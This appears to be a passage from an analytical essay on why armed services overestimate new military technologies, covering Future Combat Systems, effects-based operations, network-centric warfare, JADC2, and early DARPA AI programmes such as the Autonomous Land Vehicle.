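The Americans adapted to countermeasures in turn, so it would be the same fallacy to assume that a countermeasure is the last move. The strings of sensors ran along single roads, and North Vietnamese engineers built bypasses so quickly that drivers could avoid them. In the autumn of 1970 the Americans regrouped the strings into bands across the direction of travel, at bottlenecks where the roads converged, and included neighbouring valleys where a bypass was likely. After gunners shot down two aircraft planting sensors, crews stopped marking the drop zone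 with smoke and navigated by radio beacon instead, which let them work at night and in cloud. An experienced general who inspected the centre that season judged that it was locating and tracking trucks with a delay of less than five minutes.

The United States is still developing ways to counter GPS jamming. In May 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that let a GPS-guided bomb home in on the jammer. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the United States had tested another GPS-guided weapon, the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb, after upgrading it to resist jamming, and expected to send more to Ukraine. So far these are claims about what the devices can do, and Russian engineers will probably work on countermeasures.

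An attacker can sometimes make hiding impractical without improving its sensors. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO aircraft bombed Serb forces while Croat and Muslim armies attacked them on the ground. Serb units that stayed dispersed could not stop the ground attack, and units that massed to stop it became easy targets from the air. North Vietnam put itself in a similar position in 1972. For years it had fought only when it had enough supplies, which is why bombing its trucks hurt it so little. Nalty argues that once it had committed its army to continuous large battles, it could no longer wait for later shipments to replace its losses, and the bombing of its supply lines began to hurt it.

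NATO had no army on the ground in Kosovo, and the police and paramilitaries who were driving out the Albanian population worked in small groups that did not need tanks. The Serbian tanks could therefore stay hidden under the trees with little disadvantage.

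## Why armed services commit before the evidence is in

An armed service has to choose its weapons and teach its doctrine years before a war can test them, so it can't avoid committing on incomplete evidence. It could still commit in stages and keep its older methods until the new ones are proven, but services have often done neither, even after critics had pointed out what might go wrong. Scholars have blamed ordinary errors of judgement, military culture, competition for money, people's distance from the technical work, and desperation. Several of these causes can operate at once, but each implies something different about who will be overconfident and when.

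### Bias, culture and budgets

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* starts with psychology. The planning fallacy is the habit of estimating a project's cost and duration from the best case, while ignoring how similar projects turned out. It does most damage when a plan needs many new things to work at once. The US Army's Future Combat Systems, described below, depended on 44 critical technologies. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be ready was:

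0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10, or 10 per cent

Every engineering team could be right to feel confident, and the programme would still almost certainly be late.

Motivated reasoning is harder to correct than forgetting the record of similar projects. People accept welcome evidence if they can believe it, but accept unwelcome evidence only if they must, so a single successful test convinces them and a failed one does not. A planner who has merely forgotten the record should revise the estimate on seeing it, but a motivated planner will find a reason why this project is different.

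The cultural explanation is that the military's "can-do" ethos, which teaches soldiers to put the mission first and never accept defeat, is valuable in battle but can make an engineer's doubts look like weakness in a design review. General James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative, said that "we can do just about anything, technically", given the decision to do it. If culture is the main cause, however, services should be optimistic about only some technologies, because they welcome inventions that suit their idea of real fighting and resist the rest.

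In the organisational explanation, a programme manager's first concern is to keep the programme alive, because a cancelled programme can't prove its worth. Candour puts the programme at a disadvantage when rival managers are exaggerating. The political scientist Samuel Huntington observed that the services compete more bitterly when there is less money. If rivalry is the main cause, promises should grow when budgets shrink or a funding decision approaches, and officers should judge their own service's weapons more generously than another's. Some of the exaggeration will be strategic misrepresentation, in which the manager knows that the forecast is too high. But a manager who repeats a hopeful forecast for years may come to believe it.

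### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who built and argued about nuclear missile guidance systems, most fully in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that the people with the least doubt about a technology are often those who are committed to the programme and use its accuracy figures but do not produce them. Engineers who produce the figures have some doubts because they know what assumptions went into them and which tests went badly. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology have the most doubt. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are at the lowest point, which gives the trough its name.

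Outsiders are not necessarily better judges. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts one of MacKenzie's examples, Barry Goldwater, who questioned the accuracy of missiles in his 1964 presidential campaign. He had a point, since nobody had tested the missiles rigorously, but he had also long championed bombers.

MacKenzie sketched the curve to illustrate a pattern and did not measure it, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. It does suggest why decision-makers hear too little doubt. The officials who brief a minister or a congressional committee usually manage the programme, and few run its tests.

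### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems allows a closer look at these explanations because auditors followed it almost from the start and researchers later interviewed its staff. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a post-mortem commissioned by the Army, calls it the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. The program was meant to equip whole brigades from scratch. Francis's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Defense Acquisitions* (March 2005), put the investment at $108 billion for 18 kinds of vehicles, aircraft, sensors and munitions, plus the network linking them.

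The Army had promised to move a force overseas within 96 hours, so it wanted combat-ready vehicles that weighed under 20 tons and would fit into a C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft. Its main tank weighed more than 60 tons. The lighter vehicles would have less armour, so their crews were meant to survive by seeing the enemy first. RAND found that the two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence about nearby enemies, had the weakest technical foundations.

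The network depended on work that other programmes had not finished. Route Fifty's *GAO says Future Combat Systems pillars are on shaky ground* (2005) names the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of radios; the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, a mobile communications network; and the software meant to connect all the systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found all three behind schedule because the technologies were immature. The Army's requirements named the new radio as the primary one, which discouraged engineers from studying less capable substitutes and left the brigades with no fallback if the radio was late.

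RAND traces the Army's confidence partly to its war games. Planners had first used them to uncover problems, but the Army came to treat them as proof that the concept worked. In 2001 it halved the time for working out concepts and requirements, and it started full development in May 2003 without technical analysis of most of them. Experts warned that the weight limit was too close to a C-130's maximum load, but the Army interpreted such warnings liberally. Officials had also promised Congress and the public so much that they found it hard to back down. Some participants complained that a "propaganda campaign" had gotten ahead of the engineering.

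The auditors' warnings were public and consistent. In March 2006 GAO reported that, nearly three years into development, the programme still could not show the firm requirements, mature technologies or realistic cost estimate it should have had before starting. A year later GAO acknowledged tangible progress but repeated, according to Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007), that all the key technologies should have been mature in 2003. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) notes that Congress had by then ordered the Pentagon to decide in early 2009 whether to continue.

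Congress added to the pressure to commit early by telling the Army to field the new cannon from its Future Combat Systems programme. The Army therefore planned to begin building early versions in 2008. Defense Industry Daily's *GAO Future Combat Systems Report* quotes the auditors' warning that troops could not use these guns in the field without significant modifications. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, ended the programme in 2009. By then the Army had spent at least $19 billion, a little over a sixth of the investment planned in 2005.

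Many people inside the programme knew about the problems. The Army had hired two companies, Boeing and SAIC, to manage the design as "lead systems integrator", and put its officials beside company managers on joint teams. The integrator and its subcontractors eventually had more than 10,000 people on the programme, while the Army's office had about 870 in 2009. An Army official on the vehicle programme told RAND that he had "zero authority" to challenge his company counterpart. Some lieutenant colonels hesitated to pass bad news upwards because it might hurt their careers. Some officials thought that senior leaders therefore did not know how serious the problems were.

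RAND also reports a belief that managers "needed to maintain a positive attitude" to keep people motivated and should not dwell on problems. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses this as an example of the military's can-do culture. But RAND attributes the belief to the integrator, mainly Boeing and SAIC, though it adds that Army managers also tried to preserve harmony. The companies had a financial reason to stay positive. Because the Army controlled so much of the design, they could blame its decisions for almost any shortfall, and the Army found it hard to withhold their performance fees. The attitude is therefore weak evidence for an explanation based on military culture alone.

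The pattern fits MacKenzie's trough well, since people close to the engineering had doubts while those higher up were confident. But ignorance can only partly explain why the leaders persisted, because from 2005 they could read about the main problems in GAO's reports. They may have thought the auditors too cautious, or believed that more money and time would solve the problems. They had also promised too much to back down easily. RAND concluded that the Army's intent had been largely correct and that the failure was in the execution.

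### When a service can't afford to fail

The political scientist Kendrick Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that a new way of fighting is most likely to make a force worse when the service's commitments exceed its resources. Such a service can ask its government for more money or fewer tasks. If the government refuses both, officers hope for an invention that will let them do more with less. They then listen to radical proposals, interpret thin evidence generously and rush. They also fund the new capability by cutting older ones that are known to work, so they have little to fall back on if it disappoints.

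Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars. It had to police an empire that had just reached its greatest extent and to honour commitments in Europe. Yet within two years of the 1918 armistice it had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000, and the cabinet was telling the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The military writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart argued that fast tanks, fighting almost without infantry or artillery, would solve the problem by winning large wars and policing the colonies with far fewer soldiers. Fuller reckoned that one of the new divisions would equal at least four existing ones.

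The army tested the idea, with poor results. In a 1927 exercise its experimental mechanised force was supposed to seize some high ground, but an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The next year the same division, with reinforcements, held the tanks to a stalemate. Liddell Hart concluded that the force had needed a higher proportion of tanks. In 1934 a mixed force of tanks and infantry lost again, and the tank officers blamed its commander. Supporters of the original idea treated each failure as an argument for it, as one would expect from motivated reasoning.

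The enthusiasts had good reason to discount the defeats, because the army couldn't afford suitable vehicles for the trials and the director of the 1928 exercises had designed them to expose the force's limitations. But the defeats still didn't support their case. The head of the army nevertheless said in 1927 that he was "perfectly certain" the army was on the right lines. Its last pre-war design for an armoured division had only one infantry battalion, and four later became standard.

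The German army was also short of men and equipment, since the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men and banned tanks. But it rejected its most radical options, which were a small, elite mobile army that would strike before the enemy had mobilised and guerrilla resistance to an invasion. The guerrilla approach failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. When Germany did build armoured divisions, it trained the tanks to fight alongside infantry, artillery and engineers, much as its army had combined arms in 1918.

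The British and German armies fought in North Africa from February 1941. The British began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and guns, but lost repeatedly until the middle of 1942. Their tanks charged German anti-tank guns with no artillery or infantry to suppress them, a danger critics had warned of in the 1920s. British results improved once commanders returned to coordinated infantry and artillery attacks supported by tanks. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, General Bernard Montgomery predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, with 13,110 casualties. One accurate forecast proves little, but Montgomery was predicting a kind of battle that the British had fought many times in 1918, while Fuller and Liddell Hart had no comparable record to reason from.

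The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. By El Alamein the British also had American Sherman tanks and a large advantage in numbers, while the Germans were short of fuel. The German army's position is also debatable, because 100,000 men were hardly enough to defend the country, let alone overturn the treaty. Kuo answers that the army had a single main mission and a government that shared its aims, so its officers never felt that the service itself was in crisis. That is plausible, but it makes the theory depend on how desperate officers felt, which is harder to measure than a budget. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two American comparisons from the 1940s to the 1960s, but the sample is still small.

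Future Combat Systems fits the theory in part. The Army conceived it after the budget cuts of the 1990s, when it was also taking on more missions, and tried to replace armour with information. But military budgets were rising by 2003, and the Army kept its heavy tanks while it waited for the new vehicles, so it lost money and time on the programme, whereas the British had lost battles. A service can also lose skills without scrapping equipment. Andrews and Macdonald warned in *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (2016) that the Third Offset might let American forces' hard-won counterinsurgency experience fade as money moved elsewhere.

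### The case for overconfidence

If every officer waited for proof, nobody would build the prototype that might supply it. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* accepts that some optimism is necessary, and cites the political scientist Dominic Johnson, who argues that overconfidence helps people to seize opportunities and persevere through setbacks. Early setbacks can mislead. In 1991 a portable GPS receiver weighed eight kilograms and was difficult to use, and a sceptic could have concluded that the whole system was impractical.

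The optimists have some historical support. Kuo quotes Stephen Rosen, who looked for harmful innovations in the American armed forces for a 1991 book and found "no clear-cut cases". The mistakes Rosen did find all seemed to come from failing to innovate. But Kuo's dissertation includes a possible exception, the Army's "pentomic" division of the 1950s. The Army designed it for nuclear battlefields and abandoned it within a few years, before any war had tested it.

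But trying a new idea does not require anyone to overestimate its chances. Imagine a trial that costs $100 million and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth $2 billion. An official who knows the true odds should approve it, because the expected gain is positive:

0.10 × $2,000 million − $100 million = $100 million

If enthusiasts persuade the official that the chance is 90 per cent, it will seem worth spending up to $1.8 billion. At that price the true expectation is a heavy loss:

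0.10 × $2,000 million − $1,800 million = −$1,600 million

Overconfidence is therefore unnecessary for the small trial and ruinous for the large commitment.

Managers have a reason to sound optimistic, because committees probably do rarely fund projects whose managers admit to a 10 per cent chance of success. But this is a fault in the committees. If all managers exaggerate, no programme gains an advantage, and the committee can no longer tell which ones deserve the money. A stronger argument for optimism is that engineers who believed such odds would give up too soon. One study of company chief executives found that overconfidence helped them exploit opportunities for innovation, while another found that it distorted their investments. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reconciles the two by proposing a "sweet spot", in which people are confident enough to keep working but still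 adjust their confidence in response to results.

A company learns from its sales within a few years whether its product was a mistake, but an armed service may wait decades for a war to test its doctrine. Until then it has to rely on exercises and tests, and the British army found ways to explain away their results.

### Telling error from misrepresentation

Published forecasts do not show whether the forecaster was sincere. Even when they nearly always err in the same direction, the cause could be the planning fallacy or deliberate exaggeration. Private papers from the time would be the best evidence of what forecasters believed.

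Historians can look at what officials did to judge what they believed. People who privately expect a component to fail usually arrange a substitute if they want the programme to survive. The lack of a fallback radio for Future Combat Systems therefore suggests that its planners believed in the new one, or at least that nobody was assigned to question it. But according to RAND, the managers of the radio and mobile network programmes kept their engineers from communicating with colleagues on Future Combat Systems for several years, because they worried that word of technical problems would spread. These managers clearly knew of problems, though they may still have expected to solve them.

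Comparing many programmes would help show how much self-interest matters. If estimates become more hopeful just before a funding vote, or if officers are realistic about every service's weapons except their own, innocent error can't be the whole explanation. But self-interest can also lead people to deceive themselves, so these patterns would not show who was lying. Anonymous forecasts might, because only managers who had been misrepresenting the odds would have reason to give a lower figure than they gave in public.

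Interviews conducted after a failure are weak evidence of what officials believed beforehand. RAND's researchers spoke to officials after the programme's cancellation, when they had little reason to admit they had believed in it and many stood to benefit from recalling doubts.

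## How failed doctrine is retired and what survives

Armed forces seldom announce that a doctrine was wrong. A commander can revoke one by order, usually giving reasons that other people can check. A doctrine can also end because the government cancels the programmes built on it or closes the office that promoted it, because officials rename it, or because officers stop using it. These endings often leave no official account of what went wrong, so people who later propose the same idea have no official judgment to answer. Much of both effects-based operations and network-centric warfare survived, although the first ended by order in 2008 and the second ended in all the other ways, mostly between 2006 and 2010.

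### The Army drops the term

By the mid-2000s American officers were using "effects-based operations" to mean several different things. Van Riper distinguished these meanings in a reply printed alongside *Effects-based Operations* (Carpenter and Andrews, 2009), a defence of the concept by two Air Force colonels. The term first referred to Warden and Deptula's method of choosing targets, which Van Riper thought sensible. The Army then gave the staff cell that coordinates artillery and air strikes with troop movements a new name, the "effects coordination cell", to remind officers to use deception and electronic warfare too. Van Riper pointed out that doctrine had required this since the Korean War.

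Joint Forces Command's version, from late 2000, was far more ambitious. Its planners would map an enemy country's political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems, and work out how an attack on one would affect the others. They called this system-of-systems analysis, and it fed the operational net assessment that failed in Millennium Challenge. Gregor, writing in the journal PRISM, suggests that because the original targeting method relied on precision weapons, people associated it with the revolution in military affairs and network-centric warfare, and then extended it to planning whole operations.

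The Army dropped the term "effects-based operations" in a notice in February 2007. Small Wars Journal's *Army Doctrine Update* (2008) summarises the notice, much of which lists terms soldiers should stop using, such as "red zone", which was replaced by "close combat". The Army stated that effects-based operations were Joint Forces Command's concept, were not part of joint or Army doctrine, and were not designed for Army tactical forces. According to Van Riper, the Army also restored the coordination cell's old name.

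In the same notice, the Army told soldiers to describe any operating environment under eight headings. Six of them were the categories that Joint Forces Command used to map an enemy, a method Van Riper considered one of the concept's flaws. Part of the concept had therefore survived its first formal rejection, though the Army was not contradicting itself, since a list of headings is not a prediction. Less than six weeks later, the Air Force issued a doctrine document that explicitly endorsed effects-based operations.

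### General Mattis's order

Mattis already opposed the concept when he took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. When Van Riper attacked it in a 2005 email to Army and Marine leaders, Mattis replied that he disagreed with nothing in the message, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. On 14 August 2008 he sent his staff a two-page memorandum with five pages of guidance, and copied it to the services. Effective immediately, the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" effects-based operations, operational net assessment or system-of-systems analysis in its training, doctrine work or support for officers' education.

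Mattis's main objection was that the concept required predictions nobody could make. A planner would have to know how an enemy's leaders and society would react to an attack, but the enemy can choose its reaction and will adapt. Mattis argued that seeking this unattainable knowledge gave American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite", enlarged their staffs, slowed decisions and encouraged them to micromanage commanders in the field. He also complained that the terminology confused American officers and their allies.

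Mattis sometimes overstated the case. He wrote that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action" in war. Taken literally, that would also rule out the mission-type orders he wanted to restore, which tell a subordinate what to achieve and why, but not how. Van Riper gives the example of an order to seize a bridge to stop the enemy moving south. The commander is predicting that losing the bridge will stop the enemy. But the order allows for that prediction being wrong, because a subordinate who knows the purpose will also watch for a nearby ford.

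Van Riper used chess to argue that computing how an attack would spread through an economy was hopeless, citing an estimate of 10¹²⁸ possible games compared with 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. But useful prediction does not require working through every possibility: a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 after examining only a minute fraction of the possible games. The stronger reason for doubt is that planners who attack a foreign government don't know all its parts, and the government can change how it makes decisions, whereas chess has fixed rules and both players can see every piece.

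Mattis kept the concept for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, road networks and railways. A power grid's parts and connections are fairly stable, so an engineer can work out which substation matters most, and an analyst can check afterwards whether the lights went out. For choosing targets, he also kept nodal analysis, the study of which points in a network matter most. He credited effects-based thinking with making officers examine the possible consequences of their actions and assess more than physical damage. He had kept something close to the targeting method of 1990, without Warden's theory of how the enemy's leaders would respond. Griffith's study of bombed power systems supports that division, since the attackers could cause blackouts but could not count on them to make governments give way.

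Mattis's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He relied most on Israel's war in Lebanon in 2006. He covered three American-led air campaigns in two sentences, and referred to "mediocre results in exercises, experiments, and current operations" without describing them. He never mentioned Millennium Challenge by name, although it was his command's largest trial of the concept.

Mattis conceded that if the command had made one mistake, it was that "we fast-tracked some operational concepts" and let them gain influence before history, experiments and current operations had proved them. He wrote that most experiments fail and that this is acceptable in return for new ideas, but he objected to introducing the ideas into the forces' working methods before there was evidence for them.

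### The Air Force's answer

The concept's defenders replied that Mattis had blamed the wrong people. Carpenter and Andrews agreed that effects-based operations had come to promise "unattainable predictability", but argued that Joint Forces Command had caused this by attaching its computer models to the concept over the services' objections. Air Force doctrine already taught that war is complex, that cause and effect are often hard to trace, and that planners should try to account for the enemy's response. The two colonels wanted the command to separate the models from the concept and judge each on its merits. Thomas McInerney, a retired Air Force general, urged senior commanders to "ignore" the memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *More on EBO (Updated)* (2008).

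The defenders were largely right about the software. By Van Riper's account, the command's developers had begun to retreat in February 2006, when they renamed the concept the "effects-based approach" and separated it from operational net assessment. Mattis acknowledged that the thinking had become less mechanical but considered the term beyond repair because it had too many meanings. Removing the software also would not have solved the problem of prediction, which Warden's original theory already had.

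The defenders also questioned Mattis's motives. The Air & Space Forces Association argues that the order completed a long campaign by the ground services, which saw the concept as a threat to their budgets and their leading role. It quotes Army colonel Gary Cheek, who wrote that many senior Army leaders saw the concept as an attempt "to line Air Force coffers at the expense of land forces". The Air Force was in no position to resist, because Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had fired its civilian head and its chief of staff earlier that year. It made no public response to the order.

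Rivalry probably explains some of the critics' persistence, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. The Air Force had a similar interest in defending the concept, which gave airpower a larger share of the work in a major war. Mattis's criticism of prediction should be judged by whether planners could predict how their enemies would react.

The defenders' last argument was that the concept had worked. Colonels Carpenter and Andrews called it the basis for the success of the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won’t Do It* reports that airmen added the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. Mattis had written that precision strikes alone proved ineffective in 1991, in 1999 and in the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Carpenter and Andrews replied that it is pointless to judge any instrument of power alone, because no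 country uses one that way.

That is a fair answer to Mattis, but it also weakens the airmen's own case. If nobody can isolate the failures of bombing in 1991, the same is true of its successes, and a ground army retook Kuwait. Serbia is a better example for the airmen because it withdrew from Kosovo without a NATO invasion, but historians still disagree about how much of this was due to the bombing, the threat of an invasion, and the loss of Russian support. The 1991 war is good evidence that planning by effects helps an air force choose targets and use its bombs efficiently, but not that planners can foresee what a government will do.

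In January 2013 Deptula said that the United States was entering its twelfth year in Afghanistan using Mattis's replacement for effects-based operations, which Deptula called "Lots of Boots on the Ground". The criticism is unfair to Mattis's memorandum, since the war was nearly seven years old when he wrote it and much more than planning methods had gone wrong. But Deptula had a reasonable point that a return to what Mattis called "time-honored principles" had not brought quick success either.

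### What the order left in place

Mattis could give orders only to his own command, so he had no power over Air Force doctrine. He did not address NATO's version of effects-based operations (EBO), and he told his staff to treat the existing manuals on joint operations and joint planning as the authority on how to use effects. Carpenter and Andrews counted the word "effects" in successive editions of the planning manual and found no uses in the 1995 edition, three in the 2002 edition and 124 in the latest. They welcomed the increase as "EBO in everything but name".

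Van Riper agreed that the ideas had survived, and he deplored it. Both manuals still contained a diagram that Joint Forces Command had used to explain system-of-systems analysis. It showed the parts of an enemy's society as six overlapping circles, with a web of links and nodes running through them. He also thought the new vocabulary was empty, because one example of an effect, "defeated Red's attack", was just the task "defeat Red's attack" in the past tense. In March 2009, Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* could still quote the joint operations manual's description of an "effects-based approach".

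An opponent and two supporters of the concept all found it in the manuals, which is good evidence that it survived. But they may have exaggerated how much survived, because "effects" is an ordinary word and 124 uses of it don't amount to a theory. Mattis had read the same manuals and found very little of the original deterministic concept in them. Most likely, the vocabulary and the diagram had remained, but the promise to calculate an enemy's reactions had mostly gone.

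Tomislav Ruby, who answered Mattis in the Army War College's journal, had predicted as much. "No one individual can kill a concept", he wrote, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008). In January 2013 the Air & Space Forces Association reported that the Air Force was publicly supporting effects-based operations for the first time in more than five years. A new doctrine document, *Operations and Planning*, combined material from several older ones and endorsed "the effects-based approach to operations". It left out the software, called the approach "a way of thinking" and did not tie it to any one strategy. It even allowed for attrition, the style of war that effects-based operations were supposed to replace.

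This version is much harder to criticise, because few planners would deny that they should start from what they want to achieve. It is also harder to test, because it makes no forecasts. It therefore cannot be overconfident, but a victory is hardly evidence for it. A reader's comment on the Small Wars Journal article quotes the complaint that supporters credit successes to the concept and dismiss failures as "poorly done" versions of it.

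### Network-centric warfare fades

Nobody issued a memorandum against network-centric warfare, but it lost its main sponsor in 2006, when the Pentagon decided to close the Office of Force Transformation. The office was a personal initiative of Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, and had depended heavily on Cebrowski, who left in February 2005 and died that November. In Nextgov's *DOD decides to close Office of Force Transformation* (2006), Terry Pudas, the acting director, presented the closure as a success, saying the office had been meant to "jump-start" new thinking and had done so. Kathleen Hicks, a former Pentagon planning official then at a think tank, objected that nobody in the department would now be studying the future and applying the lessons to present decisions.

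Seven months later, Nextgov's *Defense transformation searches for new identity* (2007) reported that the successor office had about 20 people, none of them yet leading a project. The office's experiments, including a fast boat and small satellites, had moved to the Pentagon's research directorate and were continuing. Officials said that the department had embraced network-centric operations, but Pudas admitted that the armed forces still had to work out how to get a return on the investment.

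The name was also changing. In January 2007 a Congressional Research Service (2007) reading list included a report called *Network Centric Warfare*. By March the same report, with the same order number, was titled *Network Centric Operations* (Wilson, 2007), and its summary gave "Network Centric Warfare" as an alternative name. Officials may have had good reasons to prefer "Operations", since it covers peacekeeping and disaster relief as well as fighting, but it also sounds less like a claim to have found a new way of winning wars.

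The equipment was cut next. Gates ended Future Combat Systems in 2009, and CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a 2021 study by the budget analyst Todd Harrison, lists three more flagship programmes that the Pentagon cancelled or cut back: a new generation of communications satellites, a family of software-based radios and the Navy's DDG-1000 destroyer. Harrison blames immature technology and poor management. The Pentagon's office for networks and information integration could issue rules, but the services controlled the money. In 2003 the office ordered all new radios to follow one software standard, even those whose frequencies and data rates the standard did not yet cover, and the programmes struggled to work out how to comply.

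By August 2010 people had largely stopped discussing the doctrine. The Lexington Institute's *The Twilight Of Network-Centric Warfare* gave several reasons why a vision that everyone in the Pentagon embraced at the start of a decade was forgotten by the end. The doctrine's creators had been preparing for a rival great power, but the United States ended up fighting insurgents and terrorists. Adversaries could break into American networks or benefit from networks of their own. And when money ran short, the big networking projects were easy to cancel because no troops yet depended on them and they had few political defenders.

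That same month Gates proposed closing Joint Forces Command, the networks office and that office's counterpart on the Joint Staff. Department of Defense slides give the goal as a more flexible and cost-effective department, and Courthouse News reports that Gates considered Joint Forces Command an unneeded extra layer. So the command that had promoted effects-based operations and the office that had overseen the network-centric programmes both closed as part of a cost-cutting effort, not because either doctrine had been judged a failure.

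There was some reason for silence in this case. World Politics Review judged that network-centric warfare "didn't exactly fail" but relied on too simple an idea of information dominance. Many of the networks worked and stayed in use, so it would have been odd to revoke them. But nobody withdrew the claim that they would let a small, fast force see everything important and win quickly.

### The aims return

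Within a decade the Pentagon was again trying to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons, now under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). CSIS illustrates it with an imaginary hypersonic missile attack. Satellites and fighter aircraft detect the launch and track the missile, and the network helps operators choose which interceptor to fire. Meanwhile other aircraft follow the launcher, and AI searches stored surveillance data to work out where it came from. This design resembles the three grids of sensors, command and weapons that Cebrowski and Garstka described.

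Several observers worried about the resemblance at the time. Breaking Defense's *JADC2 will fail without central DoD authority* (2021), which reported on the CSIS study, called the similarities "striking and ominous". Hudson Institute's *JADC2 needs to change course* warned that the plans could amount to "Net-Centric Warfare 2.0" and meet the same friction and unpredictability as the original.

Some of the thinking had improved. The founders of network-centric warfare had admitted that they did not know whether networks would make forces more vulnerable, but Harrison assumes that the enemy will attack the networks. In a second version of the CSIS example, the enemy dazzles the satellites, jams the radars and launches cyberattacks on the ground stations, so he recommends networks that can break into smaller parts and reconnect when possible. He also wants the Pentagon to leave out business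 systems such as medical records, which the earlier effort had tried to include.

But CSIS makes the same kind of promise about the benefits as the earlier doctrine did. Harrison writes that a network's advantages grow "in a nonlinear manner" as it gains members, turning a "force multiplier" into a "force exponent". He offers no measurement to support this claim, which is close to the Metcalfe's law that the earlier doctrine had borrowed from business. By his own account, the earlier attempt had not met its aims by its target year of 2020. He still concludes that the only question is how long the Pentagon will take to achieve its vision, a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

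The new programme has since changed its name too. *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Pentagon added a letter for "combined" in August 2023 to signal that American forces fight alongside allies. In February 2024 Hicks, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced a "minimum viable" version. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that this version grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, so "information dominance", the most ambitious phrase of the 1990s, was back in official use.

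The Army has its own version, Next Generation Command and Control. Two divisions experimented with it for more than a year before a corps began replacing its older network (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). This was a more cautious start than Future Combat Systems had, though within weeks the Army awarded a contract worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

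### Why only one doctrine was revoked

Critics had attacked effects-based operations for years before 2008, so good arguments were not enough to end it. The war in Lebanon helped, probably because it let American officers point to a failure without blaming an American commander. Mattis's position also helped, because he had not developed the concept himself but ran the organisation that had promoted it, and had the authority to stop that organisation's work on it. The Army and the Marine Corps also had reasons to look for faults, and the Army had already shown that a service could reject the concept without harm.

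Network-centric warfare had no comparable opponent inside the Pentagon. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had large network-centric programmes, so a service that attacked the doctrine would have risked its own funding. Effects-based operations needed staff, software and contractors, but no new ships or vehicles. Van Riper put its cost at tens of millions of dollars between 2000 and 2007, a tiny fraction of what the Army spent on Future Combat Systems alone. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that a doctrine is easiest to revoke when a rival service opposes it and few equipment programmes depend on it.

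Even the open revocation did little to correct the mistake Mattis had admitted. He asked his staff to offer only solutions they had "properly explored, validated, and vetted", but he did not say what test a concept had to pass or who would judge the result. Joint Forces Command had also called its favourable verdicts on Millennium Challenge "validation". Three years after the order, the Pentagon closed the command.

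## Military AI programmes from 1983 to 2026: promises and tests

The American armed forces have paid for artificial intelligence research since the 1960s. Since 1983 they have also promised specific AI systems by specific dates, so the promises can be compared with the results. In the first large programme, staged demonstrations were poor predictors of success, and the software that lasted was the software that officers had tried on their own data from the start.

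### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme meant to keep the United States ahead of its technological rivals. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) notes that computer scientists called the programme unrealistic from the beginning.

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund general research on chips, vision and speech and let uses emerge later. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for a "technology base", so he built the proposal around three military machines with target dates. A history by the Good Science Project, an American group concerned with how governments fund research, covers all three machines.

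The autonomous land vehicle was the most ambitious of the three projects. DARPA wanted a scout that could drive itself more than thirty miles across a battlefield, at up to about forty miles an hour, and report what it found. Clinton Kelly, who organised the projects, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. He thought their answers were far too conservative and, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

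In May 1985 the vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of road in 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. Its camera guided it for about 85 per cent of the way. For the rest it followed a path extrapolated from earlier images, because it was moving faster than its computers could process new ones. By late 1986 it was driving at 20 kilometres an hour on a ten-kilometre track with some obstacles.

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was intended as a robot scout for the Army, which had never asked for one. It performed much worse between demonstrations than during them. A change in the light, the shadows or the road surface could alter its behaviour from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park. The contractor, Martin Marietta, ran 400 tests in two months before one demonstration, and had little time for work that would not appear in the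 next. In late 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA abandoned the milestones and cancelled the project the following April.

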